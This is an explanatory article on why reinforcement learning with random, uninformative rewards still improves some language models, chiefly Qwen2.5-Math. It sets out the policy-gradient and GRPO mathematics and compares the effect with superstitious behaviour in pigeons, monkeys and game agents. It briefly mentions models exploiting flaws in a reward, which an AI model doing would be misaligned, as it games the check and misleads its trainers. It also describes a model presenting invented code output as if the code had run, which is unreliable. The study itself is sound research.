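# What reinforcement learning teaches a model when the reward carries no learnable signal

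## How reward changes a language model, and when it carries no signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Researchers long used this method mainly for games and control problems. Developers of language models now use it to improve their models' mathematical reasoning and programming.

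*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with randomly assigned rewards raised one model's score on a standard maths test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with rewards for correct answers. The usual explanation of why reinforcement learning works, that reward separates good outputs from bad ones, does not account for the gain from random rewards. The basic mathematics of the method doesn't either, because it implies that a coin-flip reward gives the model an average push of exactly zero. The proof is short, and much of the argument about random rewards is about what it leaves out.

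### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is a program that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, written θ, which are billions of adjustable numbers. To write a response, the computer samples a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π_θ(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy, and a complete response sampled from it during training is called a rollout.

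Most of what a model can do comes from the stages before reinforcement learning. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Mid-training continues this training on a smaller, curated mixture. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mixture for the open model OLMo 2 includes school-style arithmetic problems. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example responses. All three stages use text that the model should reproduce, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score text that the model wrote itself.

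In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's responses. For a maths problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key; for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. A reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is called a ground-truth reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop that samples responses to a prompt, assigns each a reward, adjusts the model's parameters to favour the higher-reward responses, and repeats. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, each pass through the loop sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, then split the 1,024 responses into batches of 128 for successive updates.

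The reward applies to the whole response, so a lucky guess after three paragraphs of nonsense gets the same reward of 1 as a sound derivation. Reward can also only reinforce responses the model samples. Clay and colleagues point out that if the model almost never produces the right answer, an all-or-nothing reward has nothing to reinforce.

Two other measures, entropy and pass@k, are common in this literature. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. A model that divides its probability evenly between two continuations has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural-log units), and one that gives 99% to the first has an entropy of 0.06. A model with low entropy nearly always produces the same output, whether or not it is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16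 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, about 81%, so a model that usually fails on a single attempt may still be likely to find the answer within several.

The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. It is zero when the trained model and a frozen copy of the original assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Clay and colleagues say it is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward or losing its fluency. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations leave it out. Shao and colleagues also left it out, partly because it would have complicated the analysis, so their random-reward runs had no term pulling the model back towards where it began.

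### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where r(x,y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. The obvious approach, following the slope of the reward, fails because the checker has no slope. A small change in the parameters never alters its verdict on a given response. What the change does alter is how often the model produces that response. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this gives the policy-gradient formula:

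$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,].$$

Moving the parameters a little in the direction of the vector ∇log π(y|x) makes response y more likely. Multiplying the vector by the reward sets how far to move. The training algorithm averages this product over a batch of rollouts, takes a small step in the resulting direction, and samples new rollouts from the updated model.

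The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy case in which a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, samples the second, and receives a high reward. The update raises the second probability, and since the three must sum to one, the others tend to fall. If each action has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities come from exponentiating the scores and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, the update moves the scores in the direction (−0.2, +0.5, −0.3). One full step in that direction changes the probabilities to roughly (0.14, 0.68, 0.18). A language model does this at every token of a response, over a vocabulary of many thousands. Unlike the actions in the toy case, its responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one response also shifts the probabilities of others that the model did not sample.

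The formula averages over all possible samples, but training uses only some of them. According to the same textbook, the resulting estimate may point in a useful direction only on average, while single updates are noisy. Most practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, so that a response counts as good or bad relative to the reward expected for that prompt.

### Scoring each rollout against its group

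Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it has since become the standard algorithm for this kind of training. For each prompt the model produces G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

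$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{S_r}, \qquad S_r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

The advantage then replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient, and every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. The update makes the whole response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take 16 rollouts of which exactly one earns a reward of 1. The mean is 1/16. The standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), which is √15/16 or about 0.242. The rewarded rollout has an advantage of (15/16) ÷ (√15/16) = √15, about 3.87. Each of the other fifteen has (−1/16) ÷ (√15/16) = −1/√15, about −0.26. The fifteen small penalties add up to −3.87 and cancel the one large bonus exactly, as they must, since deviations from a mean always sum to zero. (This is the largest advantage that a group of 16 can produce. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration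 vs Exploitation*, state a bound that comes to 3.75 for this group size, which is slightly too low.)

If eight of the sixteen earn a reward, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare reward therefore gets a much larger advantage than a common one. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the average squared advantage exactly 1 in any group whose rewards are not all equal. Such a group gets advantages of the same overall size whether it is marked by coin flip or by a perfect examiner.

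When every rollout earns the same reward, whatever its value, each reward equals the mean, so the algorithm sets all the advantages to zero and the model does not update. A KL penalty would not change this at the start of training, because the model has not yet moved from its starting point. Shao and colleagues tested this case by setting the probability of reward to zero, and the model did not change. The same thing happens in ordinary training when problems are so easy or so hard that the rollouts are all right or all wrong.

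### Reward that is independent of the response

A reward carries no learnable signal when, given the prompt, it is statistically independent of the response, so knowing what the model wrote doesn't help predict the reward. A constant reward is the simplest case. The reward can still depend on the prompt. A scheme that gives higher rewards on geometry problems than on algebra problems, but treats all answers to any one problem alike, gives no basis for favoring one answer over another. Chen and colleagues formally define the standard example, a fair coin that gives each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the prompt or the response.

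Under this condition the expected policy gradient is zero. Fix a prompt x. Since reward and response are independent, the expectation of their product splits into a product of expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{y}[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,].$$

The second factor is always zero. Written out, it is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

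because probabilities sum to one however the parameters change. A push towards every response, each weighted by how often it occurs, adds up to no push.

The three-action policy gives a numerical example of the cancellation. The second action has probability 0.5, so half the time it is chosen and its score rises by 0.5, and half the time another action is chosen and its score falls by 0.5. The first action's score rises by 0.8 one time in five and falls by 0.2 four times in five. The more probable action's score rises more often but by less each time, and the average change is zero for both actions.

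GRPO needs a different argument, because its advantages depend on the whole group of rewards. If the sixteen responses are held fixed and the coins are fair, every pattern of heads and tails is as likely as its opposite. Swapping heads and tails reverses the sign of every advantage, and so reverses the update. The average update over all patterns is therefore zero, whichever responses the model wrote. Shao and colleagues reach the same result for a biased coin, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and all have the same distribution, so each must average zero. Both arguments apply to the plain gradient. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability too far at once, and clipping can keep the average from being zero.

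None of this makes any single update zero. Sixteen fair coins all land the same way about once in 33,000 groups, so practically every prompt produces some non-zero advantages, and the model moves. Mao and colleagues calculate how much. For fair-coin rewards the covariance of the gradient estimate, which measures its scatter around zero, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta; x),$$

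where F is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sensitively the model's output probabilities respond to each direction of change in the parameters. The noise is therefore not the same in all directions. It is strongest along those in which the model's responses to this prompt most readily change, and a different set of prompts would shake the model along different ones.

A sequence of steps with no preferred direction is a random walk. If the steps were all the same length and unrelated to each other, 300 of them would typically carry the model √300, or about 17, step-lengths from its starting point, while 300 steps in a constant direction would carry it 300 step-lengths. Practical optimisers average and rescale successive gradients, so these figures are only indicative, but the contrast holds. A model trained on random reward still moves away from its starting point, though more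 slowly than under a consistent reward, and where it ends up depends on the random seed (the number that fixes all the random draws in a run).

What should an experimenter then expect to see? Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reason that under a random reward all policies look equally good, so the training curve should be flat when averaged over seeds. Single runs may rise or fall. This is a good first approximation and probably the right default, and one consequence is that a single rising curve is weak evidence of anything. It is still an approximation, because Mao and colleagues show that a zero average gradient need not leave average behaviour unchanged. Probabilities are curved functions of the parameters. A response with probability 0.90 has log-odds of about 2.2. Raise the log-odds by 1 and the probability becomes 0.96; lower them by 1 and it becomes 0.77. The two moves are equal and opposite,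 yet the average of the results is 0.865. For a smooth measure of behaviour f and a learning rate η, which scales the size of each step, the average change from one update is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)\big),$$

that is, curvature times noise. It can have either sign. For one update it is tiny, but it accumulates at the same rate as the squared spread of the random walk. By the time runs have wandered far enough apart to behave differently, their average may have moved as well.

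### Six rewards, ordered by what they depend on

Random reward is what Shao and colleagues call a spurious reward, one that has little, no or even negative correlation with correctness. They compared several spurious rewards with ground truth and a weaker substitute for it. The table lists all of these rewards roughly from most to least informative about correct answers, with the constant reward at the bottom.

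| Reward | A response earns 1 when | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its final answer is correct | correctness |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the commonest of 64 answers from the model before training | agreement with the model's own consensus |
| Format | it contains a non-empty box for the final answer | layout |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a consensus answer that is wrong | agreement with a particular wrong answer |
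| Random | a coin lands heads | nothing in the response |
| Constant | always, or never | nothing |

Only the random and constant rewards meet the independence condition. The other four distinguish between responses, so a model can learn from any of them, though it may not learn what was intended. The place of the incorrect-label reward is debatable. It depends on more of the response than the format reward does, since matching a plausible wrong answer requires a definite answer and usually a fair amount of working. A reward for every wrong answer and no right one would be a clearer case, because it contains the same information as ground truth with the sign reversed.

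A reward that carries no information about whether a response is correct can still carry information about the response itself, so the first condition is weaker than carrying no information about the response at all. Mao and colleagues offer a test for the weaker condition. Run the training twice with identical random draws but a different answer key each time. If the key plays no part in the rewards or any other training decision, the two runs will be identical. Coin-flip training passes this test, and so does training on a format reward, which depends on whether the response contains a box and not on the key. But the format reward steadily pushes the model towards writing boxes, while the coin flip gives no consistent push. Gains from the two rewards therefore need different explanations, even though neither reward involves checking an answer.

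### Why lucky correct answers do not add up to a gain

An intuitive explanation of the coin-flip result is that a competent model gets most of its answers right, so most of the answers rewarded by chance are also right, and the model learns from those. Clay and colleagues hypothesize a version of this, in which probable responses receive more of the random rewards because they come up more often.

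The count is correct, but it covers only the rewarded responses. Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO centres each group's rewards on zero, so if most rewarded responses are correct, most penalised responses are correct too. Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts are right and the coin rewards 8. On average, the rewarded and penalised groups each contain 6 right rollouts and 2 wrong ones. The right answers then receive six advantages of +1 and six of −1, which sum to zero. With ground-truth reward, each of the 12 right answers would have an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the 4 wrong ones about −1.73. The right answers would then have a total advantage of about +6.9 on this prompt and on every other like it.

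A particular set of coin flips will often be uneven. The flips might reward seven right answers and penalise five, for a net push of +2 towards being right. The opposite set of flips is just as likely and gives −2.

High starting accuracy does not tilt the average update under random reward, even without normalisation, when rewards are 0 or 1 and no response is penalised outright. A model that is right 75% of the time gets, on average, three rewarded right answers for every rewarded wrong one. But raising the probability of any response lowers the probability of the rest. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score for "right" and one for "wrong", each rewarded right answer raises the score for "right" by 0.25 and each rewarded wrong answer lowers it by 0.75, so three increases cancel one decrease. A systematic gain under random reward therefore has to come from something the plain gradient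 leaves out, such as clipping or the curvature term. The gain in any one run may come from the particular sequence of random rewards in that run.

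## Superstitious behaviour in pigeons, monkeys and game-playing agents

In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, how hungry pigeons behaved when food arrived regardless of what they did. He kept each bird at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds.

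Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and the sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The other two birds developed no clear ritual. Skinner called this a sort of superstition because the birds behaved as though their movements produced the food. Superstitious behaviour in this sense is behaviour that persists as if it earned reward when it does not.

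Skinner attributed the behaviour to accidental reinforcement. The bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the food arrived. If the next feeding comes soon enough, it probably coincides with a repetition and strengthens the habit further. Long intervals should work less well, partly because they allow more unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit. Skinner did find one-minute intervals much less effective than 15-second ones.

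Skinner fed one pigeon once a minute. It began by turning its head sharply to the left, and over many hours this movement grew into a hopping step. When he withheld the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 more times before it more or less stopped. The hop returned when feeding resumed. After he extinguished it a second time, renewed feeding produced a different habit, walking about the cage, and the hop never came back.

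This is close to the random walk of a policy under random reward, where each learner drifts in its own direction. But Skinner's account needs more than a random walk, because under the plain policy gradient a frequent action does not become more likely on average just because it collects more of the random rewards. Skinner acknowledged that many responses go unrewarded, but held that reward strengthens a response more than the unrewarded repetitions weaken it. He also noticed that the food was not wholly independent of behaviour. Pigeons follow a fairly regular sequence after eating, so food delivered every 15 seconds tends to reinforce whatever they usually do 15 seconds after a meal.

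### Accident or existing repertoire

If the rituals arise by accident, different birds should develop different ones, each based on whatever the bird was doing when food first arrived. If regular feeding instead triggers behaviour that pigeons already have, the birds should behave alike, even those that were doing something else when the food came. Skinner's report can't show which explanation is right because, as Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, it does not give the number of sessions or how close in time each response came to the food.

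Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons food regardless of their behaviour. The food came every 12 seconds on one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds on another. Throughout each interval, an observer pressed buttons to record the bird's behaviour, using 16 categories such as preening, flapping and turning a quarter circle. Each bird had 72 to 137 daily sessions, with 64 feedings per session.

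The behaviour settled into two kinds. Soon after eating, different birds did different things, such as turning, flapping their wings or pecking the floor. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities. Later in the interval each bird switched to a terminal response, which it usually continued until the food came. All four birds eventually developed the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the food opening. Two of them then moved to a schedule on which they had to peck a key to get food, and the overall pattern hardly changed.

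The early sessions are even harder to explain with Skinner's account. At first, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were most often doing this when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened the behaviour, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked the wall in the first seven.

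Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that reward only selects among behaviours that other causes produce, including the animal's past experience, its species and the situation. When reward does not depend on behaviour, there is no selection, so the resulting behaviour must reflect those other causes. They compared Skinner's explanation to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour, then attributing the white mice at the end to "accidental selection".

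The analogy works well for a population that starts out all white, but less well for a mixed one. If a small population starts half white and half grey, chance alone can eventually make it all one colour, which biologists call genetic drift. Whether reward without information can produce an arbitrary habit may therefore depend on how mixed the behaviour was at the start. Staddon and Simmelhag accepted that a few coincidences might mislead an animal for a while, but doubted that this could explain a lasting habit.

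Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested the accidental account more directly. In their first experiment, four pigeons received food every 15 seconds, and almost at once they all behaved in nearly the same way. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned to its wall, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the wall with their breasts. None pecked the wall. Many of Skinner's rituals appeared as parts of this common pattern, so an observer who noted only each bird's most striking movement might well have recorded different rituals.

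Timberlake and Lucas next tried to influence which movement would coincide with food. They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave all four food regardless of what they did. The trained movement was then the most likely to coincide with feeding, yet it declined rapidly as the wall behaviour took over. Another group of birds went 12 sessions without food. When feeding resumed, they returned to the same wall behaviour, whereas Skinner's bird had picked up a new habit. In another test, food came only if the bird stayed away from the hopper wall. All four birds still developed the wall behaviour, at least at first, and one kept it up even though it lost food by doing so.

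Reward had some influence. The birds that had learned to turn kept a greater variety of walking movements, and withholding food eventually reduced the wall behaviour in three of the four birds. The surroundings also affected what the birds did. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of a large chamber's floor, the pigeons circled it in a way that resembled ground foraging.

These results are also evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which the bird directs its eating movement, the peck, at whatever signals food. Timberlake and Lucas did see some pecking in particular breeds and after long training, but they usually saw a larger set of food-seeking movements. Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that he had repeated it many times and that the ritual was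 "of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody could predict its form. The systematic records contradict him on the main point, since they show that the pigeon's behaviour depends on the breed, the training and the cage, but much less on what the bird happened to be doing when the food first arrived.

### Monkeys that found an order in random rewards

The pigeons' existing behaviour depended largely on their species. Animals can also bring habits from earlier training, which seems the likelier explanation for the results in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2022). Three rhesus monkeys chose between pairs of pictures on a touchscreen, with ten new pictures in each session. Five of the pictures had a hidden ranking, and choosing the higher-ranked one in a pair always earned a reward. The other five had no ranking, and rewards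 were random. The two kinds of trial came in random order, with no cue to tell them apart.

The monkeys learned the real ranking. They also chose among the unranked pictures as if these were ranked, consistently preferring some to others, including in pairs they had not seen before.

Jin and colleagues used two reward schedules for the unranked pictures. Under the neutral schedule, the chance of reward was the same whichever picture the monkey chose, and matched its recent success rate on the ranked set, about 75%. Under the discouraging schedule, a picture's chance of reward started at 30% and rose each time the monkey passed it over, to 51% after one refusal and 66% after two. This penalised favourites, so the best policy was to choose all the pictures equally often. Only the neutral schedule is strictly uninformative, because the monkey could learn from the discouraging one to have no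 preferences.

Jin and colleagues also simulated a learner that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The learner stores an estimated value for each picture, moves the chosen picture's value a little towards the reward received, and tends to choose pictures with higher values. The table compares it with the monkeys on the unranked pictures. Steepness measures how far apart the choices place the pictures on a common scale, and carry-over measures how well the order from training predicts choices in the later test.

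| Measure and schedule | Chance baseline | Q-learning | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness, neutral | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Steepness, discouraging | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Carry-over, neutral | about 0 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Carry-over, discouraging | about 0 | about 0 | 0.10 |

Under the neutral schedule, a simple algorithm with no representation of order produced almost exactly as strong an ordering as the monkeys did, probably because it updates only the value of the picture it chooses. When a picture happens to go unrewarded, its estimated value falls, the algorithm chooses it less often, and the estimate has fewer chances to recover. This is roughly the accidental reinforcement that Skinner described, and it occurs in the simulation even if it does not occur in pigeons.

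Under the discouraging schedule, Q-learning formed no ordering, while the monkeys still formed one, though it was weaker. The comparison is slightly flawed because Jin and colleagues fitted the algorithm's settings to each monkey's choices, and for two of the monkeys the fit under this schedule made the simulated learner almost indifferent to value. With the setting for one of them, and ignoring any bias to left or right, the learner would choose a picture valued at 1 over a picture valued at 0 less than 52% of the time, so it could hardly form preferences. But the fit is also evidence that reward history explained little of those monkeys' choices. The monkeys were also equally likely to repeat a choice after a reward and after a failure.

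Jin and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that the monkeys generalised from ranked sets to unranked ones. All three had previously trained on ranked sets, one for about a month and the others for years, and half the trials in every session did have a ranking, so they may have treated every set as ranked. This would explain why they imposed an order, but not which order they chose for a given set of pictures. Jin and colleagues leave that open and suggest that intrinsic preferences among the pictures may play a part.

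People behave somewhat similarly. In a human version of the experiment, *Learning of predictable rules mixed with random reinforcement in humans* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2024), 40% of participants never learned the real ranking, and they did not order the random set either. Most of those who learned the ranking also ordered the random set under the neutral schedule. Generalisation predicts this pattern, although inattentive participants would also order neither set. When having favourites reduced their reward, many of the learners stopped, but about 35% carried on. *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement* tested people with the discouraging schedule throughout and found that they still formed orderings, which neither Q-learning nor random choice could explain.

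Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Neuron Encoding of Learnability in the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, examined whether the activity of individual neurons in monkeys differs between learnable and unlearnable sets. If it does, a monkey's false ordering can't be explained solely by a failure to detect randomness.

### Software agents

A software agent has no evolutionary history of foraging, so purely accidental habits might be easier to find in agents than in animals. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small, deliberately misleading video games using A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient algorithm whose baseline is a learned estimate of future reward. In one game, Invest, the player collects coins and can hand them to bankers, who disappear and later return with more. The green banker takes 3 points and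 returns 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock. Two others return larger profits after longer delays.

Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents from different random seeds, and all five learned the same odd routine. Each agent collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to the far right of the board and waited in a corner. When the banker came back, the agent ran over, invested again and returned to its corner. Some agents always waited in the top corner and others in the bottom one. Standing next to the banker would have earned more, because the agent could have reinvested sooner.

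The payment came after 30 ticks wherever the agent stood. Training preserved the investing because an agent that stopped investing lost the payment. Running to the corner was unnecessary, and skipping it would have saved a little time, but the agent could discover this only by waiting somewhere else. Bontrager and colleagues suppose that the agents wandered off after early investments, happened to be in the corner when the money arrived, and that training then did little to discourage the trip. Rewarding a language model only for its final answer similarly allows useless steps in its reasoning.

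The run may have had some use, though. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that reaching the corner took roughly as long as the banker's delay. Each training update covered only five steps of play, far fewer than the 30 ticks between investment and payment, so the agent needed some way to tell that a payment was getting closer. Its position on the board could serve as a clock. On this reading, the agents ran to the far side because the distance was about right, and only the choice between top and bottom was arbitrary. The reward in Invest also carried information about investing, so it was not random, but it failed to correct this behaviour.

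Shared team rewards bring the problem closer to random reward. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained agents for a three-a-side sports game. Every member of a team received the same reward when the team made progress and the same penalty when its opponents did. An agent jumping in a corner could therefore be rewarded for something a teammate did. Iskander and colleagues write that this makes agents susceptible to superstition, and that they increased the batch size, the amount of play that goes into each update, to prevent it.

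They do not explain why this should work, but the statistics are simple. Suppose an agent jumps at half of its decisions, and a reward of 1 follows half of all decisions for reasons unrelated to jumping. Over n decisions, chance alone will typically make the average reward after jumping differ from the average after not jumping by about 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 decisions and 0.01 for 10,000. If jumping has a real benefit of 0.03, it will usually be hidden by chance differences in the smaller batch but detectable in the larger one.

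For a given amount of play, larger batches mean fewer updates. The accidental pushes from many small updates would tend to cancel eventually, but a large batch cancels them before the agent's behaviour changes. An agent that has updated on a coincidence jumps more often, so its next batch contains more jumping and less of other behaviour to compare it with. Larger batches would not remove the habit in Invest, where the agent was in its corner at every payment. More episodes of the same routine would only repeat the association, and the agent would have to vary its behaviour to break it.

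Iskander and colleagues also blocked actions whenever they were impossible, which they describe as essential to overcoming superstition. An impossible action does nothing, so any reward that follows it is a coincidence. They don't report measurements of superstition at different batch sizes, so their remedy is best read as practical experience consistent with the theory.

### Does uninformative reward create habits or bring them out?

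The pigeon experiments suggest that superstitious behaviour develops from existing behaviour, while the Q-learning simulation shows that accidental reinforcement can be enough to produce it. Both may play a part in the monkeys and the Invest agents. All three monkeys imposed an order, and all five agents ran to the far side of the board, but these shared patterns don't explain the particular order or corner.

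A model's existing behaviour affects what it learns even when the reward is fully informative. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained agents on text puzzles in which the usual tool for an obstacle had stopped working but another tool worked. Across 400 training runs, the share that learned to switch tools depended on how often the untrained model could be expected to try the new tool and win. A random reward is even less able to introduce new behaviour, because it cannot favour a rare success when one occurs.

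Random reward could create new habits in a language model or bring out habits it already has. Existing habits should recur across training runs that start from the same model and change when the starting model does, while new habits should differ between those runs.

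## Qwen2.5-Math trained on coin-flip rewards

Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiment bears directly on this choice because they varied the reward and the starting model separately. They released the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it later that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The detailed figures are in the first version, and the revised abstract includes the same headline gains for random and ground-truth reward.

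They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba made by training its general-purpose Qwen2.5 model further on mathematics. Academic researchers often started from this model in their work on RLVR, so an odd result on it affected how people read many other papers.

### One model, five rewards

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of maths problems with known answers. They kept the settings the same in every run and changed only the rule that scored each response 0 or 1, except that the incorrect-label run also used only the problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. Those problems were probably harder.

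Before training, the model correctly answered 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. The table gives its gains on this set in percentage points. A step is one pass through the training loop.

| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 24.2 | 24.1 |
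| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

People usually quote the 300-step figures. Between steps 150 and 300, the format run lost about eight points and the random run gained about six, so they swapped ranks. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert gave an earlier, lower set of gains, including 15.8 points for random reward and 24.6 for ground truth, in the same order as the 150-step column. The ranking of the spurious rewards therefore depends on when training stops, and I would not draw conclusions from it. The firmer result is that every reward raised the score by at least 13 points, when the chance error on a single 500-question score is only about two.

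Random reward also raised accuracy the most slowly. The other rewards raised it substantially within the first 50 steps. On a smaller version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, random reward took more than 100 steps to improve accuracy at all.

Shao and colleagues then varied the probability of rewarding each response, using 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. The run at 0 left the model unchanged. At each of the other four settings, the score fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points, at a speed that depended on the probability.

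The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is the most surprising because the model became far more accurate even though only about 250 responses, chosen at random, were rewarded over 250 steps. On average, about one of the 1,024 responses in each step earns a reward, and more than a third of steps contain no reward. A rewarded response usually receives the largest advantage possible in a group of 16.

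Four rises in four runs are only weak evidence against luck, since they would happen one time in 16 if each run were as likely to fall as to rise. Shao and colleagues provide stronger evidence: they repeated the standard coin-flip run with several random seeds and found consistent gains. They also report that once a run reached high accuracy, it stayed there. A random walk could get stuck in the same way, because a model that has settled on one way of answering produces little variety for the coin flips to act on. But a random walk should sometimes get stuck on the worse way of answering, and the standard runs did not.

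The gains were smaller on newer questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Each year's set has 30 hard questions, and Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each. On the 2024 questions, ground-truth reward added 15.3 points, and the random, incorrect-label and format rewards each added about 10, or three questions. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after Alibaba had released the model, ground truth kept a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing with so few questions, so some of those gains are indistinguishable from zero.

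They suggest that the 2025 questions differ more from the model's pretraining data, so the model has less relevant knowledge for spurious reward to bring out. The model may also have memorised answers to the older tests. Both explanations predict smaller gains on new questions, so this comparison can't show which is correct.

### The same rewards on other models

If the gains came from the rewards, they should appear in other models too. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models from three families: the general-purpose Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

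The effect of each reward depended on the model family. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly raised accuracy, even the reward for wrong answers. The OLMo models' accuracy stayed roughly the same under spurious rewards and rose significantly only with ground truth. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, improved with ground-truth and majority-vote rewards. Random reward mostly left the Llama and OLMo models' accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Smaller models also tended to benefit less, which Shao and colleagues attribute to these models retaining less from pretraining.

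They also tried two published methods that use very little supervision. One trains on a single problem with its correct answer, and the other rewards answers that match the model's own majority vote on the test questions. Both worked on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other models.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's finished version of the main model, had already been through reinforcement learning, and it barely improved under any reward Shao and colleagues tried, including ground truth. They think it had already reached its ceiling. If so, random reward brought out some of the same ability in the main model that ordinary reinforcement learning would have.

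Random rewards can also improve models from other families. Mao and colleagues later used them to raise an OLMo 2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out maths problems, and saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their setup differed from Shao and colleagues' in the checkpoint and the training prompts, among other things. Shao and colleagues showed only that, with one recipe, the same coin-flip rewards that helped one model did nothing for most others. The starting model therefore matters, and they looked for the difference between the models that would explain this.

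### Python written but never run

When asked to convert 999 to base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B explains how to do it by repeatedly dividing by six and collecting the remainders. It then writes a short Python function that does this, followed by what looks like the program's output, 4323. The correct answer is 4343. The model has no interpreter to run the code, so it generates the "output" one token at a time, like the rest of its response, and gets a digit wrong.

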